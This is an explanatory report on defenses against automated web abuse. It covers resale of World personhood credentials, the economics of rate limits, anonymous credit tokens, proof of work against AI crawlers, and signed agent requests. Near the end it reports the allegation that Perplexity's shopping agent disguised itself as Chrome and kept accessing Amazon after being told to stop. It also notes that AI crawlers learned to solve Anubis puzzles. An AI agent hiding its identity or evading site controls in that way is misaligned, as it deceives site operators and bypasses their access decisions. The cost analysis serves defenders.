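People began selling World credentials before the project formally launched. In May 2023 a Chinese news site, BlockBeats, reported that buyers in China, where World did not operate, were paying as little as $30 for credentials from Cambodia and Africa. World acknowledged "a few hundred instances", according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). Sellers had verified themselves at an Orb but had the ID delivered to someone else's app. According to Gizmodo, World clarified that the sellers were passing on IDs, not iris scans.

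The price may have fallen sharply since then. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World of creating a black market in verified accounts. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* puts the lowest price at 50 cents. That figure is one investigator's allegation about the cheapest offers, and it doesn't show how many accounts were for sale or how many worked.

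A buyer can spread the price over every use of the credential. The table is based on an assumed year of use on one site and includes a $200 synthetic identity for comparison.

| Passes per day | 50-cent credential | $30 credential | $200 synthetic identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.01 per thousand | $0.82 | $5.48 |
| 10 | $0.14 | $8.22 | $54.79 |
| 1 | $1.37 | $82.19 | $547.95 |

A $30 credential used for a year costs more per pass than a $2-per-thousand solving service if the site allows each person at most 41 passes a day. A limit of three a day would make it too expensive for an account thief who can pay up to $25 per thousand. If the credential cost 50 cents, the site would have to limit each person to 250 passes a year, about five a week, to match the solving service's price.

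As with a rack of phones, the price per pass falls if the attacker works on many sites, because a person has a different pseudonym on each site and the sites can't add up that person's passes. At ten passes a day on each of 100 sites, a $30 credential used for a year costs 8 cents per thousand passes.

The scarcity of credentials hinders abuse more when a site limits accounts instead of passes. A $30 credential costs about 115 times as much as the average American phone verification, and a 50-cent one about twice as much. The broker accused of buying 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert would have needed 46 credentials to stay within a limit of six tickets each. At $30 apiece, they would have cost $1,380, or about $5 a ticket. But reusing them for 50 such concerts would have cut the cost to about 10 cents a ticket.

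Adler and colleagues expected a credential limit to raise prices, because supply is limited and an honest holder gives up a lot by selling their only credential. That holds when the credential is useful to the seller. In 2023 few sites accepted a World ID, and its main use was to collect free WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. If people needed one to use a bank or a social network, sellers would want far more than $30, and attackers would be willing to pay more. Today's prices may therefore be a poor guide to prices after wide adoption.

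World offers three levels of proof (a selfie, a government document or an Orb iris scan), and each company chooses which to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The limited supply of irises does not protect a company that accepts selfies.

### Renting the same person again

World first responded to resale by letting sellers reclaim their IDs with another scan at an Orb, so a buyer can't be sure how long an ID will last. If sellers reclaimed their IDs after 30 days on average, a $30 ID used ten times a day would cost $100 per thousand passes, and a 50-cent one would cost $1.67. But a seller who has reclaimed an ID can sell it again, which adds to the supply. World conceded that its precautions did not entirely prevent collusion.

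Re-authentication requires the original person to come back regularly. World's app can ask for a selfie and match it against the Orb's signed photograph, which stays on the user's phone. Its new product for Zoom video calls also compares both images with the person's video. Torpey (2026) reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that one check lasts 24 hours by default and up to 30 days if the employer chooses.

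If a credential requires a new selfie from its original holder at each use, an attacker who buys it has to keep paying that person. Suppose an attacker buys a credential for 50 cents, uses it ten times a day for a year and pays the holder 5 cents per selfie. The selfies would add $182.50 to the purchase price. If each one takes ten seconds, the holder would earn $18 an hour.

| How often the check recurs | Selfies in a year | Attacker's cost per thousand passes | Time an honest holder spends |
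|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0.14 | None |
| Every 30 days | 12 | $0.30 | 2 minutes |
| Every day | 365 | $5.14 | 1 hour |
| Every pass | 3,650 | $50.14 | 10 hours |

The result depends on the price of 5 cents per selfie. At the 24 cents an hour that customers paid for image puzzles in 2023, a ten-second selfie would cost less than a tenth of a cent, and daily selfies would add about 24 cents a year. A credential holder might charge more than a CAPTCHA worker, because nobody else can take that selfie. But an attacker who needs any 1,000 people out of millions can skip those who ask for too much.

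Evidence from Idena, a blockchain network, suggests that organisers can keep the price low. Members had to prove periodically that they were distinct people, in return for rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Hidden pools of accounts formed soon after launch. A few were cooperatives, but "puppeteers" ran most and, at best, paid members each time they proved their uniqueness. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a forum post about the study, three entities controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

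The people in Idena's pools were real and distinct, and they came back whenever the network required it. The checks worked, but a few organisers still controlled a fifth of the accounts. Idena had only several thousand members and paid them to take part, so a credential that people needed for daily life might fare better. Selfie checks may also have a weakness that Idena's did not, since a buyer could try to generate a matching face with AI.

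### Iris scans and the regulators

Several authorities have objected to the way World collects biometric data. Torpey lists these cases, among others:

| Authority | Date | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya's High Court | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data collected in the country | World had induced consent by handing out WLD |
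| The Philippines' National Privacy Commission | October 2025 | Stop processing data | Payment in tokens was "undue influence", which made consent invalid |

Spain and Portugal also halted the scans in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. World said it would appeal the Philippine order, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Adler and colleagues noted in August 2024 that governments had already lifted several such restrictions.

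The payments were central to the Kenyan and Philippine decisions. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that paying poor people for their iris scans undermines their consent, and cites a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who said the money would help because life was hard. The payments also attract people who enrol for the cash and have no use for the ID, and these people are the most likely to sell it. World could remove both problems by not paying, but it would probably enrol fewer people.

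World replies that it does not keep the pictures. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb makes the iris code on the device, encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes them. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, also points out that the source code is public.

Privacy Guides (2025) objects that the iris code must be stored somewhere so the system can check newcomers against it, and that thieves could steal it. People can't replace an iris as they would a password. Publishing the Orb's software has limits too, because a visitor can't tell whether the Orb in front of them is running it. Adler and colleagues similarly thought that World's published hardware plans helped but didn't settle the matter.

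Supporters can fairly answer that the alternatives are worse. Sites that need to know who is real often ask for a photo of an identity document. In September 2026, criminals offered 170 million such documents for sale, and the identity-checking company IDScan confirmed a breach (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). With a personhood credential, one issuer checks the document once, and hundreds of sites can accept the credential without seeing the document. An outside assessment of World, summarised by Roberts (2023) in *Fortune*, similarly called it a worthy attempt with real risks, and noted that other solutions have risks too.

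### Coercion and compelled disclosure

Consent is also doubtful when the person asking has power over the person enrolling. World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices so that employees can enrol for Zoom calls, and some financial firms plan to accept. An employee who refuses would be the only person on the call without a "Human" badge. Governments have even more power, and Adler and colleagues warned that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials, since readers might dismiss anyone without a credential as a bot.

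Some of Idena's members may also have had little choice, since Ohlhaver and colleagues' phrase "at best" implies that some puppeteers did not pay people.

Adler and colleagues recommended that sites accept credentials from several issuers, partly so that people can avoid a bad one. This helps a dissident only if a foreign issuer will enrol them and local sites accept its credentials.

Even people who enrol freely could lose their anonymity later. If an issuer never recorded which credential went to whom, a court cannot obtain that information from it. A court could obtain a site's records, but these identify users by pseudonym. Adler and colleagues warned that a government that issues credentials might also compel sites to disclose their records, and that a fully private system would have to protect users even then. Smaller leaks could also weaken anonymity. If an issuer records when each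 person enrolled and the public list shows when each key appeared, anyone with both can match names to keys, although they would still need a person's private key to work out that person's pseudonyms.

The private key is on the holder's phone. With the simple nullifier in Alice's example, anyone who seized the phone and extracted the key could calculate her pseudonym on every site and look it up in the sites' records. Someone who uses unconnected accounts today can deny owning one of them, but a matching nullifier would make that hard for Alice. World has moved to single-use nullifiers, according to Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents*, which should leave less of a trail. But a site that allows one account per person must still be able to recognise a second application, and someone could demand whatever record it stores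 for that purpose.

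## Rate limits, computing puzzles and payment

The problem for many sites is visitors who act thousands of times a day, whether they are people or bots, so these sites don't need to know which visitors are human. Mozilla (2026) argues that a site that could limit how often each visitor acts would not need visitors' identities or proof that they run approved software. A site can enforce a limit by counting each visitor's actions, or it can require computing work or payment for each one.

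### What a limit counts

A rate limit is a cap on how many actions one address, account, device or credential may take in a period. An attacker who reaches the cap needs another of whatever the site counts, so the calculation for a rack of phones applies to any unit:

cost per thousand actions = 1,000 × price of one more unit ÷ actions each unit allows

The cap therefore works only if the unit is scarce. The table assumes that each unit lasts a year. It uses the average price of an American phone verification (26 cents), a $50 phone and a $30 World credential. The address row assumes a home connection rented at $4 per gigabyte and 0.1 megabytes of data per action.

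| What the site counts | Cost per thousand actions at ten a day | At one a day | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | $0.40 | $0.40 | The address and a rough location |
| Phone-verified account | $0.07 | $0.71 | Everything the account does, and a phone number |
| Device | $13.70 | $137.00 | The device's key, unless a separate attester does the counting |
| Personhood credential | $8.22 | $82.19 | A lasting pseudonym on that site |

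Cutting the limit to a tenth makes each action cost ten times as much, except on sites that count actions by address. The cost in the account row is too low for sites that close abusive accounts quickly. If an account lasted a month at ten actions a day, a thousand actions would cost 87 cents.

Counting requests by account harms ordinary readers' privacy the most, because they have to log in to see a page they could once read anonymously. The site can then link all their visits. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, points out that sites funded by advertising have a strong financial reason to keep identity information once they have it.

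### Rented home connections

Every request carries an internet address, so addresses are the easiest thing to count. Sites can often recognise addresses that belong to data centres and treat them with suspicion. Residential proxies get round this by sending a bot's traffic through somebody's home connection, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Some owners of these connections install an app that pays them for spare bandwidth, while others don't know that a free app or malware has enrolled them.

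Proxy companies commonly charge a few dollars per gigabyte and let the customer switch address as often as they like:

cost per thousand requests = price per gigabyte × megabytes per request

At $4 per gigabyte, a thousand login attempts of 0.01 megabytes each cost 4 cents, and a thousand sign-ups of 0.1 megabytes each cost 40 cents. Because the customer pays for data rather than addresses, the bill barely changes when a site cuts its limit from 100 requests per address to one. Copying large files or pages full of pictures costs more. A thousand pages of 2 megabytes each would cost $8, although most bots can skip the pictures.

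Honest visitors often share an address. A mobile network can put thousands of people behind one, and so can a VPN, which routes traffic through a company's servers to hide where it comes from. Mozilla notes that sites block VPN users indiscriminately, sometimes only because they limit requests from each address. AI agents make this worse. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that agents run in data centres from a small range of addresses on identical software, so a site that blocks one attacker may also block everyone else using the same company's agents.

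Sites try to tell apart people who share an IP address by also checking the browser type and other details of the device, which together are known as a fingerprint. Fingerprints let sites recognise visitors who have not logged in, but they work worst for people who protect their privacy, who get more CAPTCHAs and more blocked pages as a result.

### A credential with a fixed number of uses

The issuer of Privacy Pass tokens has to do the counting for rate limits, because a site can't recognise a returning visitor. The issuer also has to sign each token separately, according to *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a set of slides from the Internet Engineering Task Force.

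*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) proposed a credential that a visitor collects once and can use up to k times for each site and period. Each use produces a tag that looks random, but any use beyond the limit repeats an earlier tag.

In this example, Alice has the same private key as in the nullifier example, 3. A ticket seller allows three requests a day and gives each day a number, 2 for Monday and 3 for Tuesday. For each request, Alice picks a request number (0, 1 or 2) that she hasn't used that day and adds it to her key. She then finds the inverse of the sum, which is the number that, when multiplied by the sum, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. Finally, she raises the day's number to the power of that inverse and, as before, keeps the remainder after division by 23.

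| Request number | Key plus number | Inverse | Monday's tag | Tuesday's tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2⁴ leaves 16 | 3⁴ leaves 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2³ leaves 8 | 3³ leaves 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 2⁹ leaves 6 | 3⁹ leaves 18 |

Alice sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer approved her key and that her request number is between 0 and 2. The proof reveals neither the key nor the request number. The seller keeps a list of Monday's tags. If Alice makes a fourth request on Monday, she has to reuse a request number, so she sends 16, 8 or 6 again and the seller refuses. Request number 3 would give a new tag, but she couldn't prove that it is between 0 and 2.

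When the seller catches Alice, it learns only that one person made both requests with the matching tag, not who she is. Yun and colleagues warn that a visitor who exceeds the limit loses the guarantee that nobody can link their uses.

The number that stands for the day can also stand for a site, so one credential gives Alice a separate allowance at each site without letting the sites link her visits. An attacker who works on many sites also gets a separate allowance at each one, as with phones and personhood credentials that each site counts separately.

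A quantum computer powerful enough to reverse the power calculation could link a credential's tags. From the tag 16, it could recover the inverse 4 and then the sum 3. From the tag 8, it could recover the sum 4. With numbers of realistic size, two sums so close together would almost certainly come from the same credential. Someone could store today's tags and link them once such a computer exists. The working group stopped work on the credential on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that avoided the problem, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

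### Credits that the site can withhold

The main surviving alternative gives the visitor a hidden balance. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe the exchange. Suppose a ticket seller grants 20 credits and charges 5 to hold a seat:

1. The browser picks a random nullifier, and the seller signs it blind together with the balance of 20.
2. To hold a seat, the browser reveals the nullifier and proves that the balance covers the 5 credits, without revealing the balance. It also sends a concealed request for a new token with 15 credits and a new nullifier.
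3. The seller checks that it has never seen the old nullifier, records it and signs the new token blind.

The seller learns that somebody spent 5 credits. The browser proves that enough credits remain by showing that the new balance is a sum of powers of 2 from a fixed set, such as 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, without revealing which powers it used. A negative balance can't be written as such a sum. Unlike the tags, the tokens would stay unlinkable even against a quantum computer, because the data the seller sees contains no link between them.

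The seller can also return part of a payment, for example by taking 10 credits in advance and giving 6 back if the visitor behaves well. It can withdraw access by refusing to sign the next token. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* gives this as one reason to prefer credits to fixed-use credentials. Another is that a visitor has to finish one request before starting the next, which slows bots but may also slow a browser that loads several things at once.

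Cloudflare timed test versions of these schemes. Multiplied out, its figures give the following totals for 1,000 uses:

| Scheme | Server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA signatures, one token per use | 2.7 seconds | 812 kilobytes |
| A faster single-use token that only the issuer can check | 0.16 seconds | 160 kilobytes |
| Fixed-use credential (now abandoned) | 0.74 seconds | 289 kilobytes |
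| Anonymous credits | 1.8 seconds | 2 megabytes |

Server time is not an obstacle, since 1.8 seconds on one processor core cost two thousandths of a cent at 4 cents an hour. But both of the newer schemes are inconvenient because the issuer and the site have to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only on sites that Cloudflare serves.

Neither design stops a holder from selling access. Cryptographers once hoped that a use limit would discourage people from sharing credentials, since a borrower uses up part of the owner's allowance. Pomcor objected in *Credential Sharing* that few web services restrict use this way. Anti-bot systems now impose such limits, but holders can rent out the uses they don't need, as phone owners could with a daily quota.

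Credits even make resale safer for the buyer. Schlesinger and Katz note that spending zero credits helps pass a token securely to someone else, because it gives the token a fresh nullifier and the previous holder can no longer use it. The buyer would not have to worry that the seller might reclaim the credits, as the buyer of a World credential would, though the site could still cut off the token if the buyer misbehaved.

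### The browser makers' plan

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. The tokens would let a site that already knows a visitor vouch for them anonymously to sites that don't. In July, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) set out a draft design. PACT was not yet live at the end of that month (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*).

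The design divides the work between an anchor, which vouches for people, and a moderator, which sets a site's limits. Often the site will be its own moderator. Suppose Alice subscribes to a VPN that acts as an anchor and then visits a ticket seller for the first time:

1. The VPN company has already given Alice's browser a few endorsements, each good for one use.
2. The seller's moderator names the anchors it trusts. The browser redeems an endorsement and proves that it came from one of them, without showing which.
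3. The moderator gives the browser a credential with a hidden balance, much like the credits above.
4. On each visit, the browser shows that the balance is high enough. The moderator raises it if the visitor behaves well, lowers it if not, and can refuse to renew it.

Mozilla wants the seller to learn only whether the visitor is below the limit. Almost any site could be an anchor if it can rely on something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

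Schlesinger and colleagues measure the abuse that gets through as X × E, where E is the number of endorsements an attacker holds and X is the number of requests each resulting credential allows before the moderator revokes it. That gives the attacker's cost:

cost per thousand requests = 1,000 × price of an account ÷ (X × E)

Suppose an account costs 10 cents to verify by phone and gets ten endorsements. If the moderator needs 100 requests per endorsement to recognise abuse, the attacker can make 1,000 requests for those 10 cents. If it needs only five, the price rises to $2 per thousand requests, the same as a solving service charges. The plan's strength therefore depends on how quickly moderators recognise abuse and how many endorsements each anchor gives out.

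Attackers can choose the anchor that is easiest to fool, as they can with Privacy Pass attesters. The moderator can't tell which anchor vouched for a visitor, so, as Mozilla concedes, it has to base every newcomer's starting balance on the weakest one. Visitors with no endorsement could start by solving a CAPTCHA instead. If solves cost $2 per thousand and each credential allowed 100 requests, an attacker using CAPTCHAs would pay 2 cents per thousand requests.

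The design does not support the claim in Cloudflare's announcement that the tokens prove "that a human is in the loop". An anchor may know only that somebody pays a bill. Schlesinger and colleagues write that a moderator can't tell from the credential alone whether Alice or her AI agent is using it. Alice's standing suffers if the agent misbehaves, which is enough for a rate limit but does not show that a person is present.

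The privacy protections also hold only under certain conditions. A moderator that trusts only one anchor knows who vouched for each visitor. If a browser redeems an endorsement and shows the new credential soon afterward, the timing can link the two steps, as with Privacy Pass tokens. A dishonest moderator could give Alice a unique balance and later identify her by repeatedly subtracting one until her browser failed the check, which would reveal the balance. Browsers would have to limit how often they answer these checks.

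The blog rud.is (2026) objects that PACT would block legitimate visitors who have no anchor, including Tor users, archive crawlers, feed readers and researchers who measure the internet. It also expects attackers to farm tokens, and the obvious remedy would be hardware attestation, which Mozilla opposes. Mozilla replies to the first objection that anyone without an endorsement would face the same checks as today. That is reasonable for a person, but an archive crawler has nobody to solve its CAPTCHA. It would need an anchor for crawlers, which the draft permits, but sites would have to choose to trust that anchor.

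### Proof of work

Proof of work makes a visitor's computer do a calculation before the site responds. Dwork and Naor proposed it in 1992 as a defense against junk email. In the usual version, the site sends a random string, and the browser appends a number to it and runs the result through a hash function. The function turns any input into a fixed-length value that looks random. The browser tries one number after another until the hash starts with, say, 16 zeros in binary. That takes 65,536 tries on average, and the site checks the answer with a single hash.

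Proof of work intrudes less on privacy than any other check here because the site needs no information about the visitor. Its weakness is that attackers can pass it for very little money. If one core costs 4 cents an hour, a one-second puzzle costs about 0.001 cents, or 1.1 cents per thousand passes. A human solve costs around 180 times as much. The last column below assumes that an attacker's server is five times as fast as a visitor's cheap phone.

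| Calculation on a server core | Attacker's cost per thousand passes | Wait on a cheap phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.01 | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | $0.11 | 50 seconds |
| 3 minutes | $2.00 | 15 minutes |
| 37.5 minutes | $25.00 | 3 hours |

The cost in the third row matches the price of a solving service, and the cost in the fourth would deter the account thief whose attempts are worth 2.5 cents each. No site could ask visitors to wait as long as either row requires. An attacker who uses graphics cards or specialised chips pays much less than the table shows, so the wait would have to be even longer.

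Laurie and Clayton reached a similar conclusion about email in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who use hijacked home computers, and got similar answers. Sending records from a large internet provider showed that, at that difficulty, significant numbers of legitimate senders could not have solved puzzles fast enough to send all their mail. At three minutes a message, a club emailing 10,000 members would need about three weeks on one processor core.

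In 2003, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor suggested narrowing the gap between fast and slow computers with a puzzle that depends on fetching data from memory, because memory speed varies less between machines than processor speed does. This helps people with old computers but doesn't stop spammers from using hijacked ones. Liu and Camp, in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006), proposed giving easier puzzles to senders with a good record, so that only strangers and known spammers face hard ones. This would solve the problem for the club, which has such a record. But the site would have to recognise returning visitors, and newcomers with slow phones would still have to solve hard puzzles.

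A puzzle also works well when an attacker is trying to waste the server's time. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest one for the step where a moderator checks endorsements, because a flood of fake ones could overload the moderator. Solving the puzzle only has to take the sender as much processor time as the moderator spends rejecting a fake. If that is a few thousandths of a second, honest visitors won't notice the delay.

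### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof of work is in wide use again because of AI companies' crawlers, which copy web pages for training and search. The developer Xe Iaso released Anubis in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded the server that held Iaso's code. Anubis shows the visitor a short puzzle page and, once the browser has solved the puzzle, stores a pass that normally lasts a week. The open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg adopted it, as did UNESCO.

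In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated what it would cost a crawler to solve Anubis's puzzles. The standard puzzle took about 65,536 hashes, and he counted roughly 11,500 sites using Anubis. A small cloud server computing about 2 million hashes a second could earn a week's pass to all of them in about six minutes. At 4 cents a core-hour, that would cost less than half a cent.

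The same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. Until then, Anubis had presumably kept them out because they did not run the program on the puzzle page, not because the calculation was too expensive. Like Wikimedia's old CAPTCHA, Anubis is a simple first filter, which works only until a crawler's owner thinks the site is worth a few hours of programming.

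Supporters can answer that crawlers load far more pages than any human visitor, so the cost adds up. At one core-second per page, a billion pages would cost a crawler about $11,000. That might persuade a careless operator to stop fetching the same page repeatedly, but a company that trains large AI models could easily afford it. The real cost is far lower because one Anubis pass covers a week of pages. The standard version of the puzzle runs in JavaScript, so visitors who have switched JavaScript off can't complete it, and people with old phones wait longest.

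### Charging per request

If a site charges for access, an attacker has to pay the full price however cheap AI or labour becomes. The site also receives the money, whereas a computing puzzle only uses up electricity. The web has had a response code for this, "402 Payment Required", since the 1990s, but it had almost no practical use until recently.

Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl as a private trial in July 2025. The site's owner sets a price per request. When a crawler requests a page without agreeing to pay, Cloudflare returns code 402 and the price. The crawler can then send a new request that includes an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site's owner. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so nobody can run up charges in another company's name.

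Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in May 2025 as a way for programs to buy things online. A site gives its price in a 402 response, and the program signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the US dollar. A third party checks the payment and carries it out, and then the site sends the page. The buyer needs no account with the site.

There is no good evidence of adoption for either system. Cloudflare said in September 2025 that its customers were sending crawlers more than a billion 402 responses a day, but a 402 response is only a request for payment. The x402 project reported over 100 million payments by December 2025, a figure that includes small tests and speculation in digital tokens as well as real purchases.

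Charging also works only on crawlers that the site is willing to block. Cloudflare points out that publishers can't realistically block Google's search crawler, because they depend on the visitors it brings, and Google also uses what that crawler collects for AI answers. A crawler's operator can also avoid paying by using residential proxies, at $4 per gigabyte, to make the crawler look like an ordinary visitor. The site then still has to tell crawlers apart from real readers.

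Charging people is harder. A price of 2.5 cents per login attempt would match what the account thief can afford and cost someone who logs in three times a day about $27 a year. For a CAPTCHA worker who earns $1.50 a day, three logins would take 5% of that. Honest visitors would get a refundable deposit back, but they would still need the money up front and a way to pay online. Criminals with stolen cards or hijacked wallets would be spending someone else's money, just as the spammers Laurie and Clayton described used other people's computers.

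Payments also leave records. Cloudflare can see which company paid for which page. This matters little when the customer is a crawler, but if a person paid by the page, the record would list what they had read. Payments through x402 normally appear on a public blockchain, so anyone who connects a wallet to a name can look up the wallet's other payments.

Schlesinger and Katz suggest selling anonymous prepaid credits for software services, so that the seller knows who bought a bundle but not which requests used the credits. A news site could sell reading credits in the same way. Buyers would still need a card or a bank account, but the card company or bank would see one purchase instead of a payment for each article.

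## AI agents that act for a person

Rate limits and prepaid credits work the same way for people and programs. A CAPTCHA, however, blocks a shopper's AI agent, whose order the shop may welcome, and lets in a person paid to solve it, whom no shop wants.

The table applies this to a concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer.

| Who places the order | Is a person present? | One account per buyer? | Would the seller allow it? | Result of a perfect CAPTCHA |
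|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| A broker's employee with 49 accounts | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| A broker's bot with a paid solver | Only the solver | No | No | Pass |
| A fan's AI agent | No | Yes | Perhaps | Fail |

Software can now solve many CAPTCHAs, so the agents that CAPTCHAs still stop will often be those whose developers tell them not to try.

A seller that wants to admit a fan's agent needs to know who operates it, which customer sent it, and what that customer asked it to buy.

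### Signing a web request

Most agents that identify themselves send a line of text naming the software or connect from internet addresses that their operator has published. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a cryptographic signature instead, in a scheme usually called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

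Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant, and a customer sends it to a ticket seller:

1. The company creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a standard place on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs the seller's domain name, the address of the company's public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. It sends all this with the request.
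3. The seller's server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The seller decides whether to admit the agent, limit it, give it another check or block it.

The company and the seller don't need any earlier contact. If the signature is valid, the seller knows that the request came from someone who holds a key the company publishes, and that this is the same company as last time. Meunier and Major stress that the seller doesn't learn whether the company is honest or whether a customer authorised the request.

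The simplest signature covers the seller's domain but not the page or the order. Anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same seller until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page's address, and it can sign a digest of the order's contents to protect the number of tickets, but the draft makes both optional. If a thief steals the company's key, the company can only remove the key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

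An attacker can sign requests too. If a domain name costs $10 a year and a site allows each domain ten actions a day, a thousand actions cost $2.74, slightly more than the $2 price of a thousand solved CAPTCHAs. But a domain owner can create any number of subdomains for free, so a site that gave each subdomain its own allowance would reduce the attacker's cost to almost nothing.

Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so they accept that an operator can abandon one identity and start another. A site should therefore trust an unknown signature no more than an unsigned visit, and increase that trust only as the operator behaves well.

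### Showing that the customer approved the purchase

Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the customer an agent acts for, and payment companies have built schemes to fill that gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a substitute card number that works only within limits the cardholder has set. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth, but Visa approves the agents, and each signature is valid only for one merchant and one page. The agent can also send details that help the merchant recognise the customer.

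Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its partners, records the customer's approval itself in signed statements called mandates. A fan who will be at work when a ticket sale opens could use it like this:

1. The fan asks the agent for two tickets to a particular concert, at no more than $150 each. The fan's device turns this into an "intent mandate" with an expiry time, and the fan signs it.
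2. When the sale opens, the agent chooses two seats and the seller signs an order listing the seats and the price.
3. The agent submits the mandate with the order, so that the seller and the payment companies can check that the order is within the fan's limits.

A fan who is present for the purchase signs the exact order instead. If the agent buys four tickets by mistake, the mandate is evidence that the fan asked for two.

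| Scheme | What it proves about the operator | What it proves about the user | What it proves about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | It controls a key published at a known address | Nothing | Which site the request was for, and sometimes which page |
| Card networks' schemes | The network has registered or approved it | The agent may use that person's card | The payment is within the card's limits |
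| Mandates | Nothing by themselves | Someone with the user's key approved | The order, or the limits on it |

None of these schemes can prove that the user understood what they signed, or that 49 users are 49 different people. A broker with 49 payment cards could sign 49 valid mandates, and a seller would still need a personhood credential or some other limit to detect this. The payment schemes also don't help a site where agents read pages without buying anything.

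### How many agents there are, and how many sign

Most automated traffic does not come from agents acting for a person. The figures below measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share of requests for web content, June 2026 | 57.4% | Cloudflare, reported by PPC Land (2026) |
| Bots' share of all web requests, July–September 2026 | 35.5% | Cloudflare data, compiled in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) |
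| Growth in traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers in 2025 | 7,851% | HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) |
| Agents' share of AI-driven traffic, December 2025 | 1.7% | HUMAN Security, reported by PPC Land |
| AI bots' share of bot traffic to US shops | 1–1.5% | Akamai, an internet infrastructure company |

Cloudflare's two percentages probably differ because a person's browser also loads the images and scripts on each page, while many bots fetch only the page itself. People therefore make up a larger share when Cloudflare counts every request.

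By HUMAN Security's figures, agent traffic grew about 80-fold but was still 1.7% of AI-driven traffic at the end of the year. Most of the rest came from crawlers that collect training data. Akamai puts AI-driven traffic at 1.5% of bot requests to shops. If both shares applied to the same shops at the same time, agents would make about one in 4,000 of their bot requests.

In February 2026, hCaptcha still described real people's use of browser agents as minimal, although it expected that use to grow.

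There is no reliable figure for how many agents sign their requests, and one would be hard to produce. A site can count the agents that sign, but it can't count all agents, because one that hides successfully looks like a person. HUMAN Security identifies agents partly by their behaviour and partly by the software name they give, so its counts also miss agents that hide successfully. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how many of 200,000 leading domains have adopted standards for agents, not how many agents sign.

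### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over whether agents must identify themselves concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon also alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

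Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that the users had given permission but Amazon had not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

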